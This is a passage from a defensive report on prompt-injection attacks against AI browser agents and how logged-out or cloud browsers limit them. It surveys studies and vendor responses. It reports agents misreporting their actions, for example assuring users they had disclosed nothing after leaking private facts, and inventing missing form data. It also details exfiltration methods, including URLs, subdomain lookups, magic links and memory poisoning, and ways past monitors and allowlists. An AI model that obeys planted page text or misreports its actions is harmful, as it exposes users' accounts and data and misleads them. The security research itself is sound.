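Roesner and Kohlbrenner also considered forged actions, in which a malicious page gets the agent to fill in and submit a form on another site. They judged this possible with the same four products if an injection worked. Claude for Chrome worried them most because it could run code inside any page. In one demonstration, it followed instructions in an embedded page from another site and altered the page around it, after the user confirmed the action. If the agent doesn't have the user's session, a forged request reaches the other site as an anonymous visitor's request would.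 An attacker could still use the agent to submit a public contact form, but not to transfer money from the user's bank account.

#### How the companies responded

The researchers gave all seven vendors more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what Roesner and Kohlbrenner call thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. According to the paper, Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity did not reply, but according to a later University of Washington release, Perplexity also declined the report.

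OpenAI was right that the study used a simplified injection, but Zenity had sent the company two complete attacks in January, before the university's tests began.

Microsoft funded the study in part through gifts, and its Edge browser came out among the safer products. The published results don't look lenient toward Microsoft, though, since they show that Edge's agent was the only one that freely read tabs from several sites at once.

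In the paper, the researchers recommended that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On a question-and-answer page dated 15 April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave milder advice, to "proceed with caution". Kohlbrenner's warning in the University of Washington release was specifically about agents with access to "a browser that contains your credentials", such as those for email or a bank.

### Login details from a GitHub page

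In June 2026 LayerX, which had reported the tainted memories attack on ChatGPT, published a test of six tools: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's extension for Chrome. The user asked the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page that turned out to be malicious. One step of the puzzle sent the agent to a GitHub repository belonging to the user's employer, where it copied a username and password for SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, and gave them to the attacker. All six agents did this, and *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that none of them flagged it as a violation of their rules.

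In LayerX's "BioShocking" test, the agents copied login details from a harmless plain-text file on a GitHub page. They did not take the browser's saved passwords, although The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* gives the impression that they did. Atlas's ban on using saved passwords was therefore irrelevant to this attack.

The attack needed the user's GitHub session only if the repository was private. LayerX does not say whether it was, but its recommendations refer to "authenticated repositories", which suggests so. GitHub shows signed-out visitors a "not found" page for private repositories, so a logged-out agent could not have copied the file. If the repository was public, a logged-out agent could have leaked the same file, but the attack would have had little value because the attacker could have read the file directly.

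Solving a puzzle on a web page needs no login, so the user would have lost nothing by keeping the agent logged out. LayerX warns that a real attacker could have directed the agent to anything else in the user's browser session, including internal company tools. It advises users to decide what the agent should be able to see and to revoke that access afterwards.

LayerX had reported the problem to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed it and Anthropic attempted a patch that failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply. LayerX reported that each tool failed but did not say how many attempts it made.

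### What each attack needed

The table lists the session each attack used and the probable result if the agent had been logged out everywhere. The results in the last column are inferred, because nobody reported running these attacks without a session. The only direct evidence is the University of Washington's finding that Atlas saw the personalised version of a test page only in the logged-in setting.

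| Attack | What the user asked for | Session needed | Result when logged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing messages to WhatsApp contacts (Atlas) | A newsletter sign-up | WhatsApp Web | No contacts to read and no messages sent; the sign-up could still go ahead |
| Amazon order to the attacker's address (Atlas) | A routine request from an X thread | Amazon, with a saved card | At most an anonymous basket; no order |
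| Resignation letter to the chief executive (Atlas) | An out-of-office reply | The user's mailbox | No letter, but the agent could only write the reply's text, not set it up |
| Theft of email and files, then takeover of Slack and X accounts (Claude in Chrome) | A summary of recent emails | Gmail and Google Drive, under one Google login | No theft or takeover, but no summary either |
| Outer page copies an embedded page (Atlas) | A summary of the page | The embedded site, if it permits embedding and receives its cookie | The attacker gets the public version |
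| Embedded page copies the page around it (Atlas) | A summary of the page | The surrounding site | The attacker gets the public version; a summary of a private page would fail |
| SSH login copied from GitHub (six tools) | A solution to a puzzle | GitHub, if the repository was private | Nothing from a private repository; a public file would still leak |

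## What an injection can still do without the user's accounts

A logged-out agent can't open the user's mailbox, but it still reads strangers' pages, remembers what the user typed, opens web addresses and fills in forms. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in January 2026, is the best account of what an attacker can do with these abilities. It describes an audit of several AI browsers but doesn't name them because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a company agree on how to make a flaw public. It gives no success rates, so it shows that each attack worked but not how often.

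### Four zones and four ways across them

Trail of Bits divides the agent's surroundings into four "trust zones", whose data should not mix without some control:

- the chat, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state;
- the servers that run the language model, often another company's, where data is out of the user's hands;
- the websites the user deals with, each a separate zone with its own private data;
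- the rest of the internet, including attackers' pages and documents.

The audit then describes four kinds of violation. Untrusted text enters the chat whenever the agent reads a web page or a PDF. Private data enters the chat when the agent opens a page from a site where the user is signed in, or reads the browsing history. The chat changes the user's browser when the agent signs in somewhere or adds a page to the history. Chat data leaves when the agent makes a request to an outside site.

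Through untrusted text alone, an attacker can plant a false claim in the conversation. If the agent can also send data out, the attacker can collect what the user has told it. Giving the agent access to private data as well completes Willison's "lethal trifecta" and exposes the user's accounts.

The first short-term recommendation in Trail of Bits' audit is to isolate the agent's tools, for instance in a separate browser instance or a minimal, sandboxed browser engine. The tools then can't reuse or set the user's cookies, read or write their history, or access data that websites store in their browser. Trail of Bits says this keeps sensitive data out of the chat and prevents malicious changes to the user's browser, but it doesn't say the same of the other two violations, which come with browsing itself.

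Trail of Bits admits that isolation removes "much of the convenience that makes agentic browsers attractive", since the agent can't use services where the user is already signed in. Users could sign in again inside the isolated browser when a task requires it, which restores some convenience but takes extra effort.

### Sorting the demonstrated attacks

The auditors attacked the browsers as they found them and did not report repeating the attacks in an isolated browser. The first two columns below come from the audit. The third is an inference about an isolated browser where the user hasn't signed in to anything.

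| Demonstrated attack | Violations involved | Probable result with isolation |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | Untrusted text enters | Still works |
| Chat content sent out in a web address | Untrusted text enters; chat data leaves | Still works |
| Data taken from another, signed-in site | Untrusted text enters; private data enters; chat data leaves | The agent gets only the public page |
| Location worked out from personalised search results | Untrusted text enters; private data enters; chat data leaves | Weaker, but the IP address may still reveal the area |
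| Silent sign-in to an attacker's account | Untrusted text enters; the user's browser changes | The user's browser is safe; the agent's may not be |
| Polluted browsing history | Untrusted text enters; the user's browser changes | The history stays clean, but the visits still happen |
| Contacts and messages taken from Instagram | Untrusted text enters; chat data leaves | Fails unless the user signs in to Instagram for the task |

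Isolation protects most against theft from sites where the user is signed in. In the audit, planted text made the agent go to another service, find the user's name in the welcome message, and open a web address containing that name. Trail of Bits had found a similar weakness in Comet when Perplexity hired it to test the browser before launch. Its report, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), describes four injection techniques that extracted private information from Gmail. An agent without a Gmail session could not have opened the user's mailbox.

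The Instagram attack began with a malicious direct message. When the user asked for a summary of their page or latest message, the agent also collected contact names or snippets of other messages and sent them to the attacker. An isolated agent would have reached a login page instead. But a user who wants the summary will sign in, and the attack will then work.

To find the user's location, the auditors had the agent search for nearby restaurants and note which city came up most often. An isolated browser has no search account or past searches to personalise the results. But if it runs on the user's own computer, the search engine could still estimate the area from the user's IP address.

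The sign-in attack used a magic link, a web address that logs in whoever opens it. The auditors put a link to an attacker's account on a malicious page. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and silently signed the user's browser in to that account. The user might then enter sensitive information, thinking the account was their own. Isolation protects the user's everyday browser from this, but if the isolated browser accepts new cookies during a task, the agent itself could end up in the attacker's account and save the user's details there.

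The history attack exploited browsers that record the agent's visits in the same history as the user's, which lets an attacker fill that history with illegal sites. An isolated browser would keep those visits out of the user's history, but the requests could still come from the user's internet connection and appear in other people's logs.

Isolation on the same computer also doesn't fix outdated software. Trail of Bits found many AI browsers running weeks or months behind on security patches for Chromium, the open-source browser they are built on. An injection could send the agent to a page that attacks the browser and perhaps then reaches the user's local files.

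An earlier study, *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar division using a different method. It listed nine effects of injections on web agents and the conditions each one required. Stealing personal data and acting as the user required an active session or stored credentials. Four effects had no preconditions and applied to every type of agent, including those in remote, isolated browsers: ending the task early, trapping the agent in a loop, redirecting it to another site and making it return false information.

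The researchers tested these with comments and images on a city-guide website they built. OpenOperator, which ran in a remote browser, kept refreshing the page for several minutes until it crashed. OpenAI's Operator, another remote agent, ignored the guide and gave the user a summary about New York City. The 80–100% success rates are for 2025 models and shouldn't be assumed to apply to current ones. The conditions are more likely to still apply, because they depend mostly on what the browser holds.

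### How the conversation leaks

The simplest way for an injection to steal text is to make the agent open a web address that contains it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the full addresses visitors request, so the attacker only has to read the log. The user may see nothing, because the request can happen in the background, for example while an image loads.

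Trail of Bits leaked a user's name in this way, and found that restricting the agent to approved websites did not reliably prevent such leaks. In one variant, the agent tried to open a non-existent subdomain of an approved site, with the stolen data in the subdomain's name. The computer had to look up that name, and anyone watching unencrypted lookups could read it. In another, the agent searched Google for the data along with very unusual words, and an attacker could monitor such searches through Google's tools for website owners.

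Simple attacks of this kind have also worked on two open-source agents. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) found in *Context manipulation attacks* that text on a public paste site could get the agents to reveal their prompts and private information. Marking web content as data and adding safety instructions stopped most of the naive attempts.

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that what an agent sees on one page stays in its interaction history, and that the agent may later write it into a page on another site. They observed this both under attack and in ordinary use. If a user signs a logged-out agent in to one site partway through a task, text from that account can therefore leak through a later page that has no access to the session.

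OpenAI's defence is to let an agent load an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact address on the public web. Otherwise the agent must try another site, or the user gets a warning. OpenAI says a related check, which looks for information from the conversation being sent to a third party, applied to navigation in Atlas. Both checks work whether or not the user is signed in, so they complement a logged-out mode. OpenAI promises only that the address itself won't quietly leak the user's data. It does not guarantee that the page is truthful or safe.

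Even when an agent visits only public addresses, its choice among them can reveal private information. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learned a private fact on one website and then completed a task on another, under instructions not to disclose personal details. In one scenario, the agent read a trade union's membership list and then registered the user for a community event, either through the union or through an equally good option that named no organisation. Across all 20 scenarios, agents that had learned a private fact revealed it through their choices in 61.1% of sessions, without any injection. In about a third of those cases, the agent then assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

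Many of the secrets in that test came from account records, which a logged-out agent couldn't have read. But details that the user supplies can leak through the same kind of behaviour. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay, mixed with irrelevant personal information. A request for glucose test strips, for example, might also mention the user's recent divorce. The agents revealed irrelevant details about five times as often through clicks and navigation as through typed text, so a filter that checks only typed text would miss most of these leaks.

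### False answers

Trail of Bits used a text file on GitHub and a PDF to make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon and recommend a fictitious company that supposedly cut AI training costs a hundredfold. The auditors also made the agent describe the document as a harmless text about butterflies when asked for a summary, which would have reassured a suspicious user who asked the same agent to check it.

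Withholding logins cannot stop an injection from making the agent give a false answer, because this requires no login. The damage comes later, when the user acts on the answer with their own money and accounts. For example, a false phone number for a bank is dangerous even if the agent that found it had no access to the user's accounts.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how such a number could reappear long afterwards. Several of the agents they tested drew on earlier chats, and Comet correctly listed animals from pages that the researchers had visited over many tests. In their hypothetical example, an agent might recognise a fake bank page as phishing at the time, but later lose track of where the number came from and offer it when the user asks how to call the bank. This could happen without a prompt injection if the agent had read the page and kept its contents.

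### A flight search

Suppose Maria asks a logged-out agent to find a return flight from Chicago to Lisbon in May. To save time later, she gives it her full name, birth date and passport number, and sets a $900 limit. The agent opens a dozen travel sites, and a comment on one contains an injection that works. The rest of this example is an inference from the attacks above, and the prices are invented.

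The attacker can learn everything Maria typed, including when she is likely to be away from home. All of it would fit in a single web address. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same danger with a flight booking. It assumes that an attacker would want the whole request and would let the agent finish the task normally so that the user wouldn't notice.

The attacker can also falsify the result. If the cheapest suitable flight costs $640, the injected page could make the agent report that the best price is $880 and link to a particular seller. Maria would have little reason to doubt a price within her budget, and would pay $240 too much. The page could also make the agent skip an airline, misstate the baggage rules or stop with an invented error.

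Finally, the hijacked agent can submit her details to any form that doesn't require an existing account. It could send her passport number to a fake visa service, make provisional reservations in her name, or register her on a website using an email address the attacker controls. It can't buy a ticket unless she has given it a way to pay.

If Maria had let the agent use her signed-in browser, the attacker could still do all of this and could also use her mailbox and airline account. Depending on what those accounts contained and allowed, a hijacked agent might read old itineraries, spend her air miles, cancel another trip, buy a ticket with a saved card or expose information about the people she travels with.

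*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to that last risk without using any injection. Its agents had access to a simulated travel account and a calendar, and had to complete a booking form. One version of the form had optional fields, and the other added visible text suggesting that extra information would be useful. Among completed bookings, GPT-5.4 passed on none of the tracked details about other people through the plain form, and all of them through the version with the added text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 82% of them even through the plain form. An agent in an empty browser would have had no travel account to search, but it could still have passed on whatever the user told it about their companions.

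The same study found that having too little information can also cause problems. When a job application asked for an email address that was missing from the summary provided, three models made one up in every run. A logged-out agent that can't look up a detail may therefore invent it, which could ruin a real booking. The study's proposed remedy, checking each field just before submission, removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without further reducing task success. This check would be just as useful to Maria with the agent logged out.

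Withholding the logins protects Maria's mailbox and air miles, but not her passport number. She can end a stolen session by signing out everywhere, but replacing a passport takes time and her birth date will never change.

Maria can avoid most of this by telling the agent less. A flight search needs only the route, the dates and the number of passengers. She can check the prices against her budget herself, and enter her name, birth date and passport number when she books. Sharing less needn't make the agent less useful. Roh and colleagues found that removing irrelevant information from shopping requests raised task success by up to 17.9%.

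### Fake shops and harm to other people

A fake shop can collect personal details without an injection, because shops normally ask for them. In August 2025 the security company Guardio, which sells protection against scams, built an imitation Walmart site and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. Guardio's *Scamlexity* reports that Comet sometimes completed the order with the address and card details saved in the browser. On other attempts it refused or asked the user to finish the checkout. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* describes a test in which Comet filled a basket but would not enter payment or personal details.

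A clean browser has no saved card, so the purchase would have stopped at checkout unless the user had included the card number in the request. But an agent without logins or saved details has to ask the user for them more often, and it may ask on behalf of a fake site. In another of Guardio's tests, Comet followed a link in a fake bank email to a real phishing page, prompted the user to log in and helped fill in the form. Comet found that link in a mailbox, but a logged-out agent could reach the same page through a search result.

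Newer models are still vulnerable to ordinary fraud. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on reconstructions of 363 scam websites. Depending on the model, the agents took the harmful final step in 11% to 35% of cases. They went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. One agent questioned a $150 rental deposit to a private owner but paid it.

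These results favour withholding accounts and cards, because agents were worst at resisting the scams that need money. The 2% figure does not cover identity documents, so agents may not guard a passport number as carefully as a password. Adding one sentence to the request, saying that some sites might be scams, reduced the share of agents deceived by 24 percentage points across the three models retested. Completion of tasks on legitimate sites fell by 3 points.

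Some of the harm falls on people who never used an agent. A hijacked agent can send a false appointment request to a clinic, send abusive messages to a small business, or post a fake review on any site that doesn't require an account. If 10,000 agents read a popular page containing an injection and it works on 1% of them, the attacker gets 100 submissions, possibly from 100 different home internet connections, which would make them harder to block than if they all came from one computer. The agents' users might never find out, because nothing in their own accounts has changed.

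Shapira and colleagues suggest that agents identify themselves to websites, which could then ask for extra verification before accepting a post or a form. Agent developers, browser makers and websites would first have to agree on a standard. Until then, the clinic has to sort false requests from real ones itself.

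## Moving the agent's browser to another computer

A clean browser on the user's laptop holds none of their logins, but the laptop stores their documents and connects to their home or office network. A cloud browser runs on the provider's computer, out of reach of both. Companies already isolate their employees' browsers in similar ways. The *Capacity Enhancement Guide* (2023) from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes local isolation, which usually runs the browser in a sandbox or virtual machine (a simulated computer) on the user's own machine, and remote isolation, which processes web pages on a different computer.

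Remote agents have still leaked home addresses and private emails, because the location of a browser doesn't determine which accounts the agent can use.

### What a second computer adds

A browser can display files from the computer it runs on as well as web pages. On the user's laptop, an agent that opens a file address may therefore see the user's documents. In a cloud browser, the same address leads to files on the provider's computer. The user has to upload any document they want the agent to work on there, and a hijacked agent can then read that document but not the other files in its original folder.

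Running the browser on a second computer also protects the user's other programs. An attacker who uses a malicious page to break out of an outdated browser on the user's laptop may reach everything else on the laptop. If the browser is in the cloud, the attacker ends up on the provider's machine instead.

An agent running on the user's laptop may also be able to reach other devices on the laptop's network. *Feedback wanted*, a post on Google's Chrome for Developers site, lists routers, printers, intranet sites and company services among the things that commonly run on private networks. An attacker who changes a router's settings may be able to intercept the household's traffic. In June 2025 Chrome for Developers announced a permission prompt for websites that connect to devices on the user's local network. The prompt probably wouldn't appear if a hijacked agent opened the router's settings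 page directly, as the user might.

Some services grant access based on a visitor's network address. A university's journal subscriptions may be open to any computer on campus, and a company may let anyone in the office read the staff directory. An agent with a clean profile on the user's computer can still reach these services because they don't require a login. A cloud browser connects from the provider's address, so it can reach only what any outsider could. This also prevents legitimate uses, such as the device set-up and intranet access described in MDN's *Local network access*.

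Developers can get some of this protection without a second computer. OpenAI barred the Atlas agent from the computer's files even though the agent ran locally, and a virtual machine can also hide files from an agent. But a virtual machine normally shares the laptop's network connection, so the agent may still be able to reach the router and the staff directory.

The table shows what a hijacked agent might reach in each of the four combinations of location and login. In any of them, a connected app would add its own data to what the agent might reach.

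| Where the browser runs | No logins | After the user signs in to some sites |
|---|---|---|
| The user's computer | Local files and the local network, unless something blocks them | The same, plus those accounts |
| The provider's computer | Whatever the user typed or uploaded, and whatever the provider keeps on the machine | The same, plus those accounts |

### Theft of a local file through a clean browser

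In *Mind the Web*, Shapira and colleagues sorted web agents into three types. Extension-based agents work in the user's everyday browser and have access to its sessions. Local clean-browser agents open a new browser on the user's machine, without the user's cookies or saved passwords. Remote isolated agents run in a sandbox on another computer. The researchers tested one extension-based agent (Do Browser), one local clean-browser agent (Browser Use) and two remote agents (OpenOperator and OpenAI's Operator).

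The attacker in these tests could only post comments and images on the researchers' city-guide website. The planted text looked like help with the user's task, for example a notice that the page was out of date and a better version was available elsewhere. It didn't order the agent to ignore its instructions.

The researchers who attacked Do Browser could exploit whatever was stored in the user's browser. They got the agent to join their video call with the camera and microphone on, because the user had already allowed Google Meet to use them. They also extracted a saved Facebook password and made the agent post a false confession of theft on Twitter.

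Browser Use started with no accounts or saved passwords, but by default it could read files on the user's computer. When the user asked for a summary of the city guide, a planted comment led the agent to open the computer's hosts file and submit its contents to the researchers' server. The hosts file lists network names and addresses and is rarely secret, but an attacker could presumably have taken a tax return the same way by guessing its location.

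The researchers also ran Browser Use with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, repeating each attack 20 times per model. File theft and posting on social media succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials. They sometimes reworded the more complex attacks to suit a particular model, so the rates reflect what a persistent attacker could achieve. A newer model would probably follow the injected comment less often, but if it did, it would have access to the same files.

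Shapira and colleagues did not report trying to steal a file through the remote agents, which they classed as having no access to the user's file system. The evidence for the remote browser's advantage therefore comes from its design, not from a failed attack. For local agents, they recommend blocking file addresses, among other limits. The makers of Browser Use replied that protection requires measures such as lists of approved sites and accounts with limited privileges. A list that left out the researchers' server would have stopped this theft, although Trail of Bits later found ways around such lists.

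### Operator, a remote browser with the user signed in

OpenAI launched Operator for US subscribers to its Pro plan on 23 January 2025. The agent worked in a remote browser that had none of the sessions on the user's own computer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), when a task needed a login, Operator asked the user to take over the remote browser and type the password there, then carried on with the task. OpenAI called this takeover mode, and promised that Operator would not collect or take screenshots of anything the user entered while in control.

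Takeover mode kept the password from the model, so an injection could not make the agent repeat it. But once the user had signed in, the remote browser held a session that let the agent use the account. The launch post mentions a button for logging out of all sites, which suggests that sessions lasted until the user or the website ended them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for Operator's successor, cookies in that product persisted "across sessions for convenience". A user could sign in to a travel site on Monday and still be signed in on Friday when asking the agent to read strangers' posts.

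OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports tests on 31 injection scenarios that had each worked on an earlier version of the model. The model was susceptible in 62% of them without protections, 47% with added instructions alone and 23% after all the changes to the model. OpenAI judged only one of the remaining failures truly concerning. A separate monitor, which paused the task when it detected a suspected injection on the screen, caught that one. The monitor also caught 76 of 77 attempts from OpenAI's red-teaming sessions, in which testers try to break a product's defences. It wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300.

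OpenAI built these tests from attacks it already knew about, so they were weak evidence about new ones. Within weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past the monitor. *ChatGPT Operator*, a February 2025 post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a user asking Operator to investigate a problem report on GitHub, where strangers can post them. Text in the report sent the agent to another website where the user was signed in. The agent copied private details from the user's account page there and typed them into a page that Rehberger controlled.

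Rehberger obtained a private email address from the discussion site Hacker News, and an address and phone number from Booking.com. The attack also worked with an account at The Guardian. All of this information was in online accounts, so running the browser on another computer did not protect it. If the user had never signed in to those sites, or had signed out before the GitHub task, the agent would have found only their public pages.

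Rehberger had much less success in getting Operator to change anything. OpenAI had trained it to request confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email, and in tests on 607 tasks it did so in 92% of the cases where it should have. It generally requested confirmation when Rehberger tried to make it press an "update" button, although a change to a GitHub status went through once. It rarely did so before typing text. The confirmations therefore protected the user's accounts against changes better than they protected the information in them.

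Even the protection against changes depended on how the user worded the task. Shapira and colleagues got Operator to post an embarrassing comment from the user's account on the researchers' city guide. The user had signed in there, asked for a summary and told the agent to handle the task "end-to-end" while they went for coffee. When the user left out that phrase, the researchers found it much harder to make Operator post without asking first.

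Rehberger gave OpenAI the details about three weeks before publishing. The demonstrations worked fairly reliably for another two weeks and then stopped, though OpenAI did not explain what it had changed. Rehberger advised users not to give Operator access to sensitive sites such as their main email, and to consider creating separate accounts for it.

OpenAI moved Operator to a model based on o3 in May 2025 and merged it into ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent" in July. It has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent too, and now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which has its own cloud browser.

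### ShadowLeak and the connected mailbox

An agent can read a user's email without any browser session if the user has connected the mailbox as an app. Typically, the user approves the connection once, and the email provider issues a token, a string of characters that grants access to the mailbox. The AI company's servers send this token with each request. In a logged-out browser, the agent would see only a login page at gmail.com, but it could still read the user's inbox through the app. Clearing the browser's cookies doesn't cancel the token, so the user has to disconnect the app separately.

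In June 2025 researchers at the security company Radware demonstrated an attack on deep research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Deep research ran on OpenAI's servers, and users could connect Gmail to it. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes the attack, which began with an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked for research on their recent emails, the agent read the attacker's email along with the others. It then took an employee's name and address from another message and sent them to the attacker's server. Nothing on the screen alerted the user.

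A simple version of the attack worked about half the time. Radware reports that a refined version succeeded every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. The email about restructuring materials that OpenAI reproduced in 2026 appears to be a version of the email used in this attack.

Logged-out browsing removes the private data from Willison's lethal trifecta, but connecting a mailbox restores it. The mailbox also makes the agent easier to target. To attack an agent that reads only public pages, someone has to plant text where the agent is likely to go. If the agent reads the user's email, anyone who knows the address can attack it with a message that gets past the spam filter. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome had a similar result to ShadowLeak, but used a signed-in Gmail session instead of a connected app.

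In the attack Radware describes, the user had enabled both Gmail and web access for the task. Without Gmail, the agent would have had no emails to leak, and without web access it would have had no obvious way to send them out. Radware's claim that the attack was impossible to prevent because the user didn't have to click on anything is therefore too strong. But some useful requests need both Gmail and web access, such as a report that compares a supplier's emailed offer with prices on the web.

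Running the agent remotely also made the theft harder to notice. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer's web filters and laptop monitoring had no suspicious request to detect. An agent in a browser on an office laptop would at least have sent the data through the office network. Radware sells security products and promoted one for AI agents alongside the findings, but OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and fixed it.

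#### The fix and the follow-up

Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August, and Radware published its findings on 18 September. Eight days later, Radware reported new attacks on ChatGPT's connected apps, which its *ZombieAgent* describes. ShadowLeak had sent data out by having ChatGPT add it to the web addresses it opened. OpenAI had blocked this by the time of the new report, but the researchers found a way to send data out without altering an address.

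They also used a shared file to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak data again in later conversations. In another variant, the attack collected email addresses from the user's inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same malicious email to each one. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. In 2026, it described a crawler-based check on web addresses that is aimed at leaks of this general kind.

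Radware demonstrated the attacks mainly with Gmail, but it lists Outlook, Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub among the services that attackers could use in the same way. Each holds data that an attacker could steal, and each lets other people send the user messages or share files that can contain the instructions to steal it.

OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent warned about sign-ins and apps together, since either could expose emails and files and let the agent act for the user. In its example, the user asks for a restaurant suggestion based on their calendar and recent emails, and a malicious comment on a web page tells the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail. OpenAI advised users to enable only the apps needed for the current task. A user who follows this advice can have an agent plan a holiday in a logged-out browser without giving it access to the mailbox they connected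 for a different task.

### What the provider's machine exposes

With a cloud browser, the user must also trust the provider with their session cookies, which are on its computers after a sign-in. Embrace The Red points out that OpenAI staff could technically have accessed Operator users' session cookies and everything they entered into it. Breaking into the provider's systems might also give an intruder many users' sessions at once, instead of the one person's sessions they would get from a laptop.

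With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI kept the browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted the conversation, and for up to 90 days afterwards. A limited number of authorised staff and outside contractors could view them to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve the models. Takeover mode kept the password out of the screenshots, but they still showed the pages that the agent opened after the sign-in. A local agent also sends the pages it reads to the model, which usually runs on a company's servers, so it offers less privacy than users may expect. The main difference is that the session cookies stay on the user's computer.

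A hijacked agent may also be able to use the files and tools on the remote machine. Rehberger noticed that the computer running Operator had local web servers whose purpose OpenAI had not documented. Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, found that the cloud version of that product could run code with internet access that appeared unrestricted by default. It also kept each task's files in a folder that later tasks could open, and Willison had accumulated 171 of these folders.

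Suppose a user uploads bank statements for the agent to summarise, and a month later asks it to compare vacuum cleaners. An injection in a product review could, in principle, make the agent open the old statements and send them out, without any website login or access to the user's laptop. Users can restrict internet access for the code the agent runs to a list of approved domains, but the agent might still leak the statements through its browser. Deleting the statements after the first task would be safer.

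## Which tasks fail when the agent cannot sign in

When OpenAI gave ChatGPT Work a cloud browser in July 2026, the browser could not sign in to any website. This was stricter than the logged-out mode in Atlas, where the user could approve a login partway through a task. OpenAI added sign-in later, but the first version shows what people can and can't do with an agent that has no website logins.

### The public-pages-only browser

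OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a help page, explained in July that the browser worked only on public pages. It did not accept credentials, use autofill or a password manager, sign in to websites or complete payments. OpenAI suggested using it to:

- check whether a restaurant had a table;
- find an item in stock at a nearby shop;
- find flights that matched the user's dates and preferences;
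- ask businesses for quotes through public forms;
- compare the availability of a product across several websites;
- follow a parcel on a courier's public page, with details drawn from the user's connected mailbox.

If a site required a login or a payment, the task stopped, and ChatGPT could return the page for the user to review. The browser could save cookies between tasks, but OpenAI said the cookies did not let the browser sign in. OpenAI also told users not to share passwords or payment details in the chat.

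The last example on the list depended on private data, a tracking number in the user's mailbox. The agent couldn't open the mailbox in the browser, but a connected app could supply the number, which the agent then entered on the courier's public page. An injection on a public page could therefore still have put the mailbox, or any other connected app, at risk. When an app could do the whole job, ChatGPT might use it instead of the browser. The ban on logins therefore limited users who had connected their mailbox and calendar less than those who had connected nothing.

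### What an agent can do without an account

Some tasks need only public pages. If a user wants to know which of three hardware shops has a particular drill in stock, a login adds little or nothing. Most of OpenAI's examples are like this. Requesting a quote also needs only public pages, although the user has to give the agent a name and contact details for the form.

Other tasks are possible without an account, but the result is worse. Suppose one hotel charges $180 a night, or $155 for members of its loyalty scheme, and a second hotel charges everyone $165. A logged-out agent will recommend the second hotel, even if the user belongs to the first hotel's scheme and would pay $10 less there. The user may never notice, because the answer looks complete. The agent also has no access to saved addresses, past orders or seat preferences. Users can make up for much of this by including their memberships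 and preferences in the request, but a hijacked agent could then leak those details.

In a third group of tasks, the agent can do everything except the last step. For example, it can find a flight and leave the user to pay for it. This handover can be awkward with a cloud browser. A basket filled in the cloud would probably not appear on the user's laptop, which doesn't have the shop's cookie. The user might get a link to the right product but have to choose the size and delivery date again.

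Some tasks are impossible without an account, such as reading email, cancelling a subscription or changing the delivery address on an existing order. After OpenAI allowed sign-in, it added several example tasks to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, including comparing plans in the user's utility account and updating records in accounting software. Another was finding and saving apartment listings. A logged-out agent could find listings but usually couldn't save them, because websites usually keep saved listings in an account.

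The same request can fall into different groups on different websites. One restaurant takes bookings from anyone who leaves a phone number, while another requires an account or a card deposit.

### How much people ask for in each group

The best public evidence on what people ask browser agents to do comes from Comet, Perplexity's browser. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack et al., 2025) covers Comet's use between 9 July and 22 October 2025. Five of the paper's six authors work at Perplexity and one works at Harvard. They took a random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent and used an automated classifier to sort all their requests to it by topic. Productivity accounted for 36% of requests, learning and research for 21%, media for 16%, shopping for 10%, and jobs and travel for about 7% each.

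The study doesn't report which requests needed a login, so the table gives a rough estimate based on sorting the study's narrower categories into the four groups. The percentages come from the study, but the sorting relies on judgement about what each kind of request usually requires.

| What a logged-out agent could do | Kinds of request | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| The whole task | Research, news, sports, trip planning | 11% |
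| The task, with a worse result | Shopping, flights, hotels, restaurants, online videos | 15% |
| Everything but the last step | Shopping and travel requests that included filling a basket, buying or booking | At most 3% |
| Little or nothing | Coursework, documents, spreadsheets, email, calendars, project management, account settings, social media, professional networking | 51% |
| Unclear | Programming, investments, image and video editing, games, music, job applications | 16% |
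| Not classified by the study | | 4% |

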